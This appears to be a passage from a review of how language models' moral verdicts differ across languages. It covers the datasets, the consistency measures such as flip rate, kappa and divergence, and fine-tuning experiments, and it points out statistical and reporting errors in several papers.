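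Annotators recruited online chose one of the two actions. For 194 scenarios per language, they also explained their choice and rated the principles and factors behind it. For another 294 per language, they only chose. (These numbers match the paper's total of 5,256 instances only if the three annotators' answers are counted separately in the first group and each scenario is counted once in the second.) In the paper's running example, someone who finds a lost wallet might hand it to the police, return it to its owner or give the money inside to charity. UniMoral's annotators said what they would do, which is slightly different from giving a verdict, because someone who would return the wallet in person may think that taking it to the police is fine too.

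Only three people judged each scenario in each language, and a majority of three is an unreliable measure of what a population thinks. If 60% of Hindi speakers and 60% of Russian speakers prefer the same action, three randomly chosen speakers of either language will favour the less popular action about 35% of the time, so the Hindi and Russian labels will differ in about 46% of cases. If 80% of each population prefer the same action, the labels will still differ in about 19% of cases. Fine-tuning on these labels would teach a model cultural differences that don't exist.

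UniMoral's scenarios started out in English, according to Kumar and Jurgens's original paper. A later paper by Farid and colleagues, including Kumar and Jurgens, nevertheless describes both the scenarios and the judgements as native to each language. It uses UniMoral to argue that translation can't be the main reason why models do best in English. UniMoral does partly control for translation, because the people who labelled the Hindi version read the same translation as the model. However, awkward Hindi might still confuse a model more than it confuses a Hindi speaker.

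UniMoral's dilemmas are less local than its answers because they come from psychology tests and English-language forums. A dilemma that arises mainly in Hindi-speaking families would be included only if it had also appeared in one of those sources. The original Chinese version of CMoralEval doesn't have this limitation, and neither does JCommonsenseMorality, a Japanese collection of short sentences about everyday acts.

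Many languages have no comparable dataset. UniMoral has labels from Arabic and Hindi speakers, but none of these datasets has labels from speakers of a sub-Saharan African language. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models performed worse on moral dilemmas in Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese.

### Survey answers

Polls such as the World Values Survey and those of the Pew Research Center include far more than three people. A typical question, such as whether divorce can be justified, produces a range of answers in each country. A developer can keep the share of people who gave each answer instead of reducing them to a yes or a no, so the data still show when a country is evenly divided.

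The drawback is that the questions give so little context. A respondent who says that cheating on taxes is never justifiable hasn't said what to do about a struggling sister who hides some of her income, and people usually ask chatbots about the second kind of problem. The answers are also grouped by country, and the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used show how poorly countries correspond to languages.

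Lee and colleagues built their training set from the World Values Survey's questions, not from respondents' answers. They had language models extract a list of values from the questionnaire, then sampled three values for each side of a dilemma. Qwen3-32B wrote a story around each conflict, then five characters to go with it, which produced 500 stories and 2,500 characters per language. The labels came from the characters' priorities.

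### Matching the texts to the aim

| Material | Languages | Size | Origin of the cases | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB | 5 | 2,170 scenarios | English, translated | English labels |
| Multilingual MoralExceptQA | 6 | 148 scenarios | English, translated | Majority of participants in the original studies |
| Histoires Morales | French, with English originals | 12,000 stories | English, adapted | English story's norm, with a sample checked in France |
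| MCLASH | 6 | 1,852 situations | English, adapted | A described character's priorities |
| UniMoral | 6 | 488 scenarios per language | English, translated | Choices of three speakers of each language |
| CMoralEval, as translated | 6 | 6,072 items per language | Chinese, translated | Chinese labels |
| World Values Survey | Many | 13 questions in Vicario and colleagues' study | Pollsters' questions | Spread of answers in each country |

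Translated cases with one label per case are the natural choice for training a model to give consistent judgements across languages. Each story should say where it takes place, and its translations should keep that setting. Before training, speakers of each language should give their own verdicts on at least a sample, so that the developer can remove or relabel cases on which communities really differ. Histoires Morales comes closest, with its French check of 500 entries, although it moves the stories to France. MMRB covers more languages but has no such check. It also excludes ambiguous cases, so a developer would need to add some, or the model will get little training in saying that a case could go either way.

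Cultural fit requires judgements from the people the model is supposed to match. UniMoral's labels are too noisy to train on case by case, and more annotators alone won't fix that. If 60% of both populations favour the same action, majority labels from 25 people in each language would still differ about a quarter of the time. It is better to keep the proportions, as surveys do, and train the model on a 60–40 split rather than on the majority label. Surveys already supply proportions for broad topics, but somebody would have to collect them for detailed cases.

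The test texts should come from a different source than the training texts. MMRB's paragraph-length cases are based on its sentence-length ones, so a model trained on one length and tested on the other may see the same case twice. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-32B both to write their training stories and to adapt MCLASH, and both sets pair a situation with a character. A higher score on MCLASH could therefore partly reflect practice with that format and that model's style. They also tested on the translated MoralExceptQA and the English dataset MoCa, which are better checks because neither uses the character format or stories by Qwen3-32B.

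The origin of the labels matters even more. If fine-tuning on English labels moves a model away from its Chinese users' views, a test with English labels will score that change as an improvement. A developer who trains on MMRB could test consistency on the translated MoralExceptQA, which doesn't come from ETHICS, and then test the model in Chinese on the original CMoralEval. If consistency rises while the CMoralEval score falls, the model has probably become more consistent by moving away from Chinese judgements.

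## Measuring how far verdicts differ between languages

Testing a model before and after training produces thousands of verdicts, which have to be summarised in a few numbers. The choice of numbers matters because a model can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different verdicts on many of the same cases, as Model B did earlier. The example below is also invented, but larger. A dataset has five cases labelled acceptable ("yes") and five labelled not acceptable ("no"), and a model judges all ten in English and in Chinese.

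| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| English verdict | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Chinese verdict | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

The model gets two cases wrong in each language, one of each label, and never the same ones.

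### Counting verdicts

The accuracy gap is the model's highest accuracy in any language minus its lowest. Here that is 80% minus 80%, or zero. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes with the language. The verdicts differ on cases 1, 2, 6 and 7, so the flip rate is 40%.

If each case has two possible verdicts and the same label in both languages, the verdict flips exactly when the model is right in one language and wrong in the other. The flip rate is therefore at least the accuracy gap between the two languages and at most the sum of their error rates. If accuracy is 80% in both languages, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

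The accuracy gap also depends entirely on the best and worst languages, and chance alone can produce one. Suppose a model's true accuracy on the 148 scenarios of MoralExceptQA is 80% in all six languages. If its errors fell independently in each language, its best and worst scores would still differ by about eight points on average. (Real errors tend to fall on the same hard cases, which narrows this somewhat.)

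The standard deviation across languages takes every language's accuracy into account. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the average accuracy divided by the number of languages minus one. Because the distances are squared, one language with very low accuracy can raise the result a lot. If nineteen languages have a standard deviation of 2 points and a twentieth scores 30 points below their average, the figure rises to about 7. A moderate spread across all twenty could produce the same figure, so the worst score is worth reporting too. In the ten-case example, the standard deviation is zero because it too is calculated from each language's total, not from individual cases.

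The flip rate does look at individual cases, but it can flatter a model that gives nearly the same verdict on everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement between two languages with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the verdicts agree on six cases out of ten, so observed agreement is 0.6. Half the verdicts in each language are yes. If the two sets were unrelated, both verdicts would be yes on a quarter of the cases and no on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

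Suppose a strict model condemns 95 out of 100 cases in each language and has a flip rate of only 6%. Its kappa is just 0.37, because it approves eight cases in at least one language but only two of them in both. The flip rate is more useful for measuring how often users get conflicting answers, while kappa is more useful for checking whether the model picks out the same acceptable cases in both languages.

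Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two languages. Observed agreement is the share of language pairs that agree on a case, averaged over all cases. If the verdict is yes in four languages and no in two, 7 of the 15 pairs agree. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all the answers. Both values then go into the formula above. A single kappa for six languages can't show whether one language differs from the rest or all six disagree a little, so the flip rate for each pair is worth reporting as well.

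None of these measures shows the direction of the flips. A flip rate of 10% might mean that the model is more lenient in Chinese in all of those cases, or that half the flips go each way. The difference in the share of cases condemned does show the direction, but flips in opposite directions cancel out, as in the ten-case example, where the difference is zero.

If "ambiguous" is a third possible verdict, the plain flip rate counts a move from "acceptable" to "ambiguous" the same as a move from "acceptable" to "not acceptable". A weighted kappa can count the smaller move as half a disagreement.

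### Using probabilities

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its verdict can flip between languages even when these probabilities barely differ, as when "yes" has a probability of 51% in English and 49% in Chinese. The verdict can also stay the same when the model is far less certain in one language, as when "yes" has a probability of 95% in English and 55% in Chinese. Clausen and colleagues recommend assessing a model's certainty as well as its consistency, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is one way to compare both.

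For two sets of probabilities P and Q, let M be their average. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over the possible answers, of P × log(P/M). With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for a complete reversal. The move from 51% to 49% gives 0.0003, and the move from 95% to 55% gives 0.17.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measured divergence across several languages at once. They found the probability distribution with the smallest average divergence from the answer distributions in all the languages, and reported that average. They tested answers in English, Chinese, German and Japanese on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights, using questions that GPT-4 had written and translated. They applied the same measure to paraphrases,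 so the effects of translation and rewording can be compared on one scale. They concluded that large models (34 billion parameters or more) were fairly consistent across both translations and paraphrases. They compared the models with people in English only, partly because bilingual volunteers are hard to find.

Moore and colleagues put the maximum divergence for two opposite answers at about 0.46, but their printed formula, with base-2 logarithms, gives 0.31. Using natural logarithms and taking the square root of the result does give 0.46. Divergences from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same logarithm base and both or neither took the square root.

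The divergence also gives a perfect score of zero to a model that assigns "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each in every language, even though its users get random answers. One of the paper's more surprising results is that, across related English questions on the same topic, the chat version of Llama 3 70B was about 60% more inconsistent than the base model, which has had only pretraining. Fine-tuning may have made the answers less consistent, but a base model that rarely favours either answer strongly would produce the same pattern.

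A model's answer probabilities aren't always available. *Do large language models rank moral values?*, a 2026 test of moral competence, left out Anthropic's Claude for this reason. It also ran its five models with reasoning switched off, because the researchers couldn't extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model is evenly split between two answers, a hundred runs estimate that split to within about ten percentage points either way, but this takes a hundred times as many queries.

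### Comparing verdicts with people's answers

Cultural fit needs human answers to compare with, and the simplest comparison is a correlation. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, took country averages from the World Values Survey (19 behaviours, 55 countries) and from a 2013 Pew survey (8 topics, 39 countries). For open models, they compared the probabilities of sentences such as "In {country}, {topic} is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never justifiable", using five such pairs of terms. They asked OpenAI's chat models for a number between −1 and 1 instead. They then calculated Pearson's correlation, r, between model scores and survey scores:

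r = covariance of the two sets of scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. None of the models had extra training on moral or cultural data.

| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
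| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Size alone clearly doesn't ensure a high correlation, since Gemma does far better than either Llama model. Even a high correlation doesn't show that a model's ratings match people's. If people rate four acts 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a model rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 although the model is much harsher. The figures in the table also combine differences between topics with differences between countries. People nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce, so a model that has learned only this, and nothing about how countries differ, will still get a positive correlation. A better test of cultural knowledge is to correlate the model's ratings with people's across countries, one topic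 at a time.

Mohammadi and colleagues also measured the average distance between model scores and survey scores. It was largest for political violence, at 0.95 on a scale with a range of 2. Vicario and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o mini its questions in the survey languages, also found scattered answers on political violence. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English and varied only the name of the country, which suggests that language isn't the only cause of the problem with this topic. Because of that design, their study measures how well models predict opinion in a named country and can't show whether a verdict changes when someone asks in Arabic.

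In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave models the same moral dilemmas in different languages. Their dataset, MultiTP, turns the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas into text. They wrote 460 scenarios in English and used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages. Presenting the two groups in each dilemma in both orders brought the total to 98,440 prompts. They gave these to 19 models, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, and compared the results with the Moral Machine's 40 million human decisions.

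They describe a model's preferences in each language with six numbers: how often it spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the model's six numbers (m) and the human ones (h):

misalignment = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + (h₂ − m₂)² + … + (h₆ − m₆)²]

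Each number lies between 0 and 1, so the score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. When Jin and colleagues averaged scores over languages, weighted by number of speakers, only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6. A model that is off by about 25 percentage points on each of the six preferences would score 0.6.

GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because it was too decisive. For example, it always spared humans over pets, which human players don't always do. If 70% of people would spare the younger person, a model that always does so is 30 points off, and one that does so in 70% of scenarios is exactly right. This standard makes sense for describing a population but is odd for giving advice, since a model can improve its score by choosing the minority's answer in some scenarios. It also conflicts with consistency, because a model that spares humans over pets in every scenario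 and language never changes its verdict on that question but still loses points.

The models' preferences clearly varied by language, with a standard deviation across the 107 languages ranging from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. (The paper's text describes this as variation in misalignment, but its formula uses the preferences themselves.) Llama 3.1 70B gave animals more weight in one group of languages, including Georgian and Filipino, than in any other. Another group included English, Finnish and Chinese. These groups look little like the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of human players, so they probably don't reflect the model adapting to local opinion.

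In most models, misalignment had no significant correlation with a language's number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in Icelandic. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against a bias towards high-resource languages, but number of speakers is a poor proxy for amount of training text. Bengali has about ten times as many speakers as Dutch but much less text online. The model could also have different preferences in Chinese and Luxembourgish despite the nearly equal scores, since its answers could be equally far from the human answers in different directions.

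In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) used a psychological questionnaire, the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, instead of dilemmas. Respondents rate its 36 statements from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The ratings yield average scores for care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. Aksoy gave the questionnaire 100 times per language to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish.

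The scores varied with the language on all six moral foundations. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 4.23 for proportionality in English, French, Spanish and Russian, and 3.30 in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. GPT-4o mini averaged 2.59 for equality in the first group of languages and 3.08 in the second, but its proportionality scores were almost the same in both. The two GPT models were generally the closest to the answers of 100 human respondents in each of six languages, and all the models were further from them in Arabic and Japanese than in English.

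Aksoy concludes that the models don't simply impose English norms on other languages, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. English differed little from most of the other languages, with Spanish the main exception, and small differences are what one would expect if English norms had spread. The paper's very small p-values add little support, because a hundred runs of one model on the same 36 statements can't be treated as a hundred respondents, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

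An instruction not to include "any negative sentences on the subject of the prompt" may also have affected the scores, because the lowest answer on the scale is a negative sentence. If models followed this instruction more strictly in some languages than in others, their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to morality. Clausen and colleagues also warn that questionnaires designed to describe human psychology may be less informative about models. The questionnaire collects self-descriptions, so a model could score the same in two languages and still give different verdicts on the paternity case.

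The models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues included several from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. None of the four studies tested a frontier model released in 2026, so their figures are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

### Separating language from noise

Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so a raw flip rate mixes the effect of language with ordinary randomness. Suppose a model calls a case acceptable 60% of the time in both English and Chinese. The language makes no difference, but an English answer and a Chinese answer will still disagree 48% of the time, as will two English answers.

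This same-language flip rate is the baseline to subtract. Let p be the probability of "acceptable" in English and q the probability in Chinese. For one answer in each language, the chance of a flip is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For two separate answers in English it is 2p(1 − p), and for two in Chinese it is 2q(1 − q). Subtract the average of the two same-language rates from the cross-language rate, and what remains is exactly

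excess flip rate = (p − q)²

When p and q are equal, the excess is zero, however often the model's verdict changes between runs. Over a dataset, the excess is the average of (p − q)² across cases, and two separate runs in each language are enough to estimate it.

Many studies avoid randomness by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. Li and colleagues did this and ran each condition once. Rerunning a prompt at this setting gives nearly the same answer, but if the model is almost evenly divided on a case, a trivial change of wording can still flip its verdict. Since translation changes every word, paraphrases in the same language are a fairer baseline than reruns for measuring differences between languages.

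MultiTP provides a baseline for how often rewording alone changes a model's answer. Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Any two paraphrases got the same answer 81% of the time, so rewording changed the answer about 19% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, which by a common rule of thumb counts as moderate agreement. If one of these models had a flip rate of 25% between English and Hindi, only about six percentage points of that could be attributed to the language.

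The most careful attempt to separate the effect of language from noise concerns politics. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test, in English, Spanish and French. They sent each statement separately and ran the test four times. They then repeated it with new machine translations, and again with paraphrases made by translating each version into German and back. The table gives the shift from English in four of their comparisons, in Political Compass units. Negative numbers mean further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

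| Comparison | Official translation | New translation | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Spanish, economic | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.2, French, economic | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen 2.5, Spanish, economic | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish, social | −1.21 | −1.32 | −1.23 |

Mistral's shift appears with every wording. GPT-5.2 always shifts left in French, but nearly twice as far when the questions are paraphrased. GPT-3.5 shifts right in Spanish with both the official translation and a new one, but not with the paraphrases. Qwen appears stable until the questions are paraphrased. Using only the official translations would have led to the wrong conclusions about GPT-3.5 and Qwen.

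Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked how much each shift depended on particular statements by drawing random sets of the statements 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the shift each time. The shifts that stayed clearly on one side of zero were all more than twice their standard deviation across the four runs, so randomness between runs is unlikely to explain them. Wording is harder to rule out, because paraphrasing the English statements moved four of the five models by 0.9 to 2.5 units on the economic axis with no change of language, although the researchers collected the answers to the original and paraphrased statements in separate sessions. The same design would work for moral cases, with verdicts in place of coordinates.

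The order of the answers is another source of noise. Moore and colleagues found that most of the models they tested below 34 billion parameters favoured an answer because of its place in the list. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) estimates position effects in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Most are small, but Luna's are distinguishable from zero. The paper reports larger effects for the verdict itself, above 0.4 for Luna without reasoning, versus less than 0.1 for position. If such a bias varies by language, it will look like a difference in moral judgement. Presenting the answers in both orders, as MultiTP does, controls for position effects. Asking both "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this wrong?" helps expose a general tendency to say yes.

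Refusals should be counted separately. GPT-3 refused 12.1% of MultiTP's dilemmas, and newer models refused considerably more, especially when the choice involved gender. Jin and colleagues avoided many of these refusals by writing the start of the model's answer, to the effect that the car should save one group. This yields more verdicts, but the model might never give them to a user.

Li and colleagues excluded refusals along with failed and unreadable answers, which left as few as 762 valid verdicts for their 847 Reddit dilemmas in one condition, a loss of 10%. If the flip rate among those 762 were 10%, the rate across all 847 could be anywhere from 9% to 19%, depending on how the model would have judged the missing 85. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, since models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions. Leaving out refusals also hides cases where a user gets advice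 in English but a refusal in Chinese, which is itself a difference in treatment. It is safer to report the flip rate for cases answered in both languages alongside the share of cases answered in only one.

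## Fine-tuning in one language and testing the others

The simplest way to see whether moral training carries over between languages is to train a model in one language and test it in others. Zhou and colleagues did this five times with LLaMA-3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each time, they fine-tuned it on correctly labelled MMRB cases in a single language, then measured its accuracy in all five languages. The table shows their results, in per cent, for the sentence-length cases, which have two possible answers. The accuracy gaps and most of the averages were calculated from their figures.

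| Training language | English | Chinese | Russian | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Average | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 79.7 | 76.2 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 74.5 | 25.3 |
| English | 94.2 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 70.6 | 78.4 | 28.7 |
| Chinese | 91.9 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 78.4 | 31.9 |
| Russian | 91.2 | 81.8 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 12.7 |
| Vietnamese | 90.1 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 85.1 | 78.1 | 83.5 | 12.0 |
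| Indonesian | 91.5 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 11.6 |

Average accuracy rose every time, but the gap between the best and worst languages widened after training on English or Chinese. English training raised the best score by 5.9 points (English, from 88.3 to 94.2) and the worst by only 2.5 (from 63.0 in Indonesian to 65.5 in Vietnamese). It improved accuracy in every language but left Vietnamese further behind English. After Chinese training, Indonesian accuracy fell by three points.

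Zhou and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages are the better source of training data, with Indonesian first and Vietnamese second. They suggest that such data fill gaps left by pretraining. Part of the effect, though, arises simply because training helps most in the language of the training data, so training in a language where the model is weak raises its lowest scores.

Measuring what carries over requires comparing how training in different languages affects the same untrained language. Indonesian reached 78.1% after Vietnamese training and 78.5% after Russian training. Vietnamese reached 81.4% after Indonesian training and 80.3% after Russian training. Russian has far more text online than Indonesian or Vietnamese, but training in it worked about as well. By contrast, training in English or Chinese did little for the two weakest languages.

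### Errors in the published figures

The paper lists each score with its gain over the untrained model, but some of these gains don't match its own baseline table. It reports that Chinese training raised the Indonesian score by 1.5 points, but according to the table the score fell by 3.0. It also reports that Indonesian training raised Vietnamese accuracy by 27.1 points, which would require a baseline of 54.3%, but the table lists 65.2%.

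The higher figure is more likely to be right, because it fits the printed average of 74.5% and four of the five printed gains for Vietnamese. But the lower figure, 54.25%, also appears in the paper's text as the lowest Vietnamese score, so it isn't a stray misprint. If it were correct, the accuracy gap before training would be about 34 points, and all five training runs, including those in English and Chinese, would have narrowed it.

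The claim that Indonesian transfers best on the sentence-length cases depends on this error. Averaged over the four untrained languages, the printed gains are 9.5 points for Indonesian training and 8.9 for Russian. With the table's baseline, Indonesian drops to 6.8. (The comparison slightly favours Russian, since both weak languages are among its four.)

For the paragraph-length cases, the column for Russian training is probably a copy of the one for English training. Four of the five scores match exactly, and the fifth differs by 0.1. Russian also scores 76.4% after Russian training but 79.9% after Chinese, while everywhere else a language scores best after training in that language. The other columns repeat the earlier pattern, with a gap of 15.0 points before training, 23.1 after English, 19.1 after Chinese, 7.0 after Vietnamese and 5.5 after Indonesian.

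Zhou and colleagues also misread their significance tests. They compared languages using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in another. Most comparisons were not significant, and they take this as a sign of inconsistency. But a non-significant result means the test found no reliable difference, so it can't be evidence of one.

More seriously, the paper doesn't give the number of training examples or explain how the researchers separated them from the test cases. If the Indonesian version of a story was in the training set and the English version was in the test set, the model could have scored well by reproducing the verdict it had memorized. Training on deliberately wrong labels in any one language lowered accuracy in all five.

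The paper reports no flip rates, but its accuracies limit what they could have been. Before training, English and Indonesian verdicts must have differed on at least 25.3% of cases, the difference in accuracy. After Indonesian training, the error rates were 8.5% and 15.8%, so the verdicts can have differed on at most 24.3% of cases, the sum of the two. If the test cases were the same both times and every answer was readable, the model became more consistent between English and Indonesian. For every other combination of language pair and training, the possible ranges overlap, so the accuracies can't show whether consistency improved.

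### The DPO loss and the French stories

Most other single-language experiments on values use direct preference optimisation. A loss is the number that training tries to make smaller, and for one pair of answers the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here x is the case, w is the preferred answer and l is the other answer. π(w|x) is the probability the model now gives to w, and π₀(w|x) is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The first logarithm is positive if training has made w more likely, and the second is positive if training has made l more likely. The difference between them measures how much training has increased the probability of w relative to that of l.

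The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to that gain. A small β lets the model move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that number is small.

At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If w then becomes twice as likely and l half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

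The DPO loss has no term for the model's answer to the same case in another language, so any effect there has to carry over from the training language. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, argues that DPO's effects should carry over. Because the loss depends on the difference between two answers, a method for ranking answers can work in several languages even if it gives higher scores in one than in another, as long as it ranks answers correctly within each.

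*Histoires Morales* and its English source contain the same 12,000 stories, so Leteno and colleagues could use them to test this. They first measured the difference between the languages without any fine-tuning. When asked to choose between the two actions in a story, with the moral norm stated, Mistral 7B Instruct (a small model from the French company Mistral) picked the moral one in 93.8% of English cases and 83.6% of French ones. The gap was much smaller for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 97.9% in English and 97.2% in French on the stories it answered, although it refused about 116 stories in French and only 29 in English.

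The researchers put Mistral's disagreement between English and French at 10%, which is the difference in accuracy between the two languages. The flip rate, the share of stories on which its choice changed with the language, seems to have been higher. The researchers set these stories aside for a follow-up analysis, and the size of that set implies that there were 1,837 of them, or 15%. Together with the accuracies, this would mean that Mistral made the moral choice only in English on about 13% of stories and only in French on between 2% and 3%.

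Some of these stories are hard to judge in any language. In one, Kent wants to secure the yard where his children play. Installing cameras counts as moral and installing an electric fence as immoral. Mistral chose the cameras in English and the fence in French. A classifier that Leteno and colleagues trained to recognise immoral actions was right 83% of the time on stories where Mistral's choices agreed across languages, and 72.6% of the time where they didn't.

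The DPO experiment used a different model and a different measure. Leteno and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral, with β set to 0.1, on pairs of moral and immoral actions from the same story. Some runs rewarded the moral action and others the immoral one. The researchers then compared the model's perplexity for the two actions in held-out stories. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, so the action with the lower perplexity counts as the preferred one.

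By this measure, the model preferred the moral action in only 44% of English stories and 49% of French ones before fine-tuning. These figures are the baseline for the training results, rather than the 93.8% and 83.6%. Training on 8 pairs changed the model's preferences little, 84 pairs shifted them visibly, and after 840 pairs the model almost always preferred whichever kind of action the training rewarded. English preferences moved slightly more easily than French ones. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about half a point of the original 58.7%, even after 8,400 pairs.

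The paper reports no result for a model trained in one language and tested in the other, and it leaves multilingual DPO to future work. The experiment shows how few examples it takes to change a small model's moral preferences in either direction, but it does not test whether training on 840 English pairs would change the model's preferences in French. The researchers could have tested this without new data by training on the English pairs and measuring perplexity on the French versions of the held-out stories.

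### Japanese text or Japanese labels

An older study did test models in a language other than the one used for fine-tuning, and it also separated the language of the training text from the nationality of the people who labelled it. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) used short sentences from JCommonsenseMorality, labelled by Japanese annotators, and similar sentences from ETHICS, labelled by annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai machine-translated each set into the other language, which gave four training sets of 14,000 sentences, and then applied DPO to three models built for Japanese, with the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on the Japanese test sentences.

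| Labels | Language of the text | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 55.6 | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 78.4 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| Japanese | English | 67.7 | 70.3 | 76.3 |
| English-speaking countries | Japanese | 49.1 | 63.2 | 75.5 |
| English-speaking countries | English | 53.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 |

Translating the Japanese-labelled sentences into English lowered the models' scores by 6 points on average. Keeping the text in Japanese but using labels from English speakers lowered them by 15. Jinnai concludes that moral judgements may transfer less well across cultures than across languages. These results are a good argument for paying Japanese annotators if a developer wants cultural fit in Japanese.

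I would put less weight on the size of the difference. The test sentences come from the same collection as the best training set, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with their style. If culture were the whole explanation, the pattern should reverse on the English ETHICS test, but it does so only for CALM2, which scored 78.3% after training on ETHICS and 46.6% after training on the Japanese set. Swallow scored higher on ETHICS after the Japanese training (78.8%) than after training on ETHICS (66.1%). The third model, llm-jp, never got above 41%, which is worse than guessing. Jinnai wrote all the instructions in Japanese, even for English sentences, because the models couldn't follow the answer format in English, and this may have distorted the ETHICS scores.

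In a second experiment, Jinnai trained CALM2 on general chatbot questions translated from English. A scoring model chose the preferred answers, and only about 0.4% of its training messages were in Japanese. CALM2's accuracy on the Japanese moral test rose from 55.6% to 72.1%, while its ETHICS accuracy fell from 75.4% to 61.2%. Jinnai writes in the conclusion that both improved, but the paper's own table contradicts this. Jinnai suggests that training on Japanese text weakened the model's English.

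The Japanese and English tests contain different sentences, so neither experiment can show whether the verdict on a given case became more consistent.

### Do values carry over to other languages?

The clearest evidence comes from political opinions. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) examined whether a model has one set of opinions or a separate set for each language. They tested models on 239 statements from European voting advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and found few differences between the languages. That similarity could have been a coincidence, so they fine-tuned the models in English to shift their opinions and checked whether the opinions in the other four languages shifted too.

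One study used DPO on 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos to train Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B to agree with one side and disagree with the other. On most policy issues, the models' opinions shifted by about the same amount in all five languages. The one significant difference named in the study was in the right-leaning Llama's answers on expanding the welfare state.

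Each policy issue has only 16 to 55 statements, so the tests could easily have missed modest differences. But the shift in the four untrained languages is evidence of transfer, which a lack of significant differences alone wouldn't be. Weeber and colleagues note that they studied only Western, high-resource languages and trained only in English.

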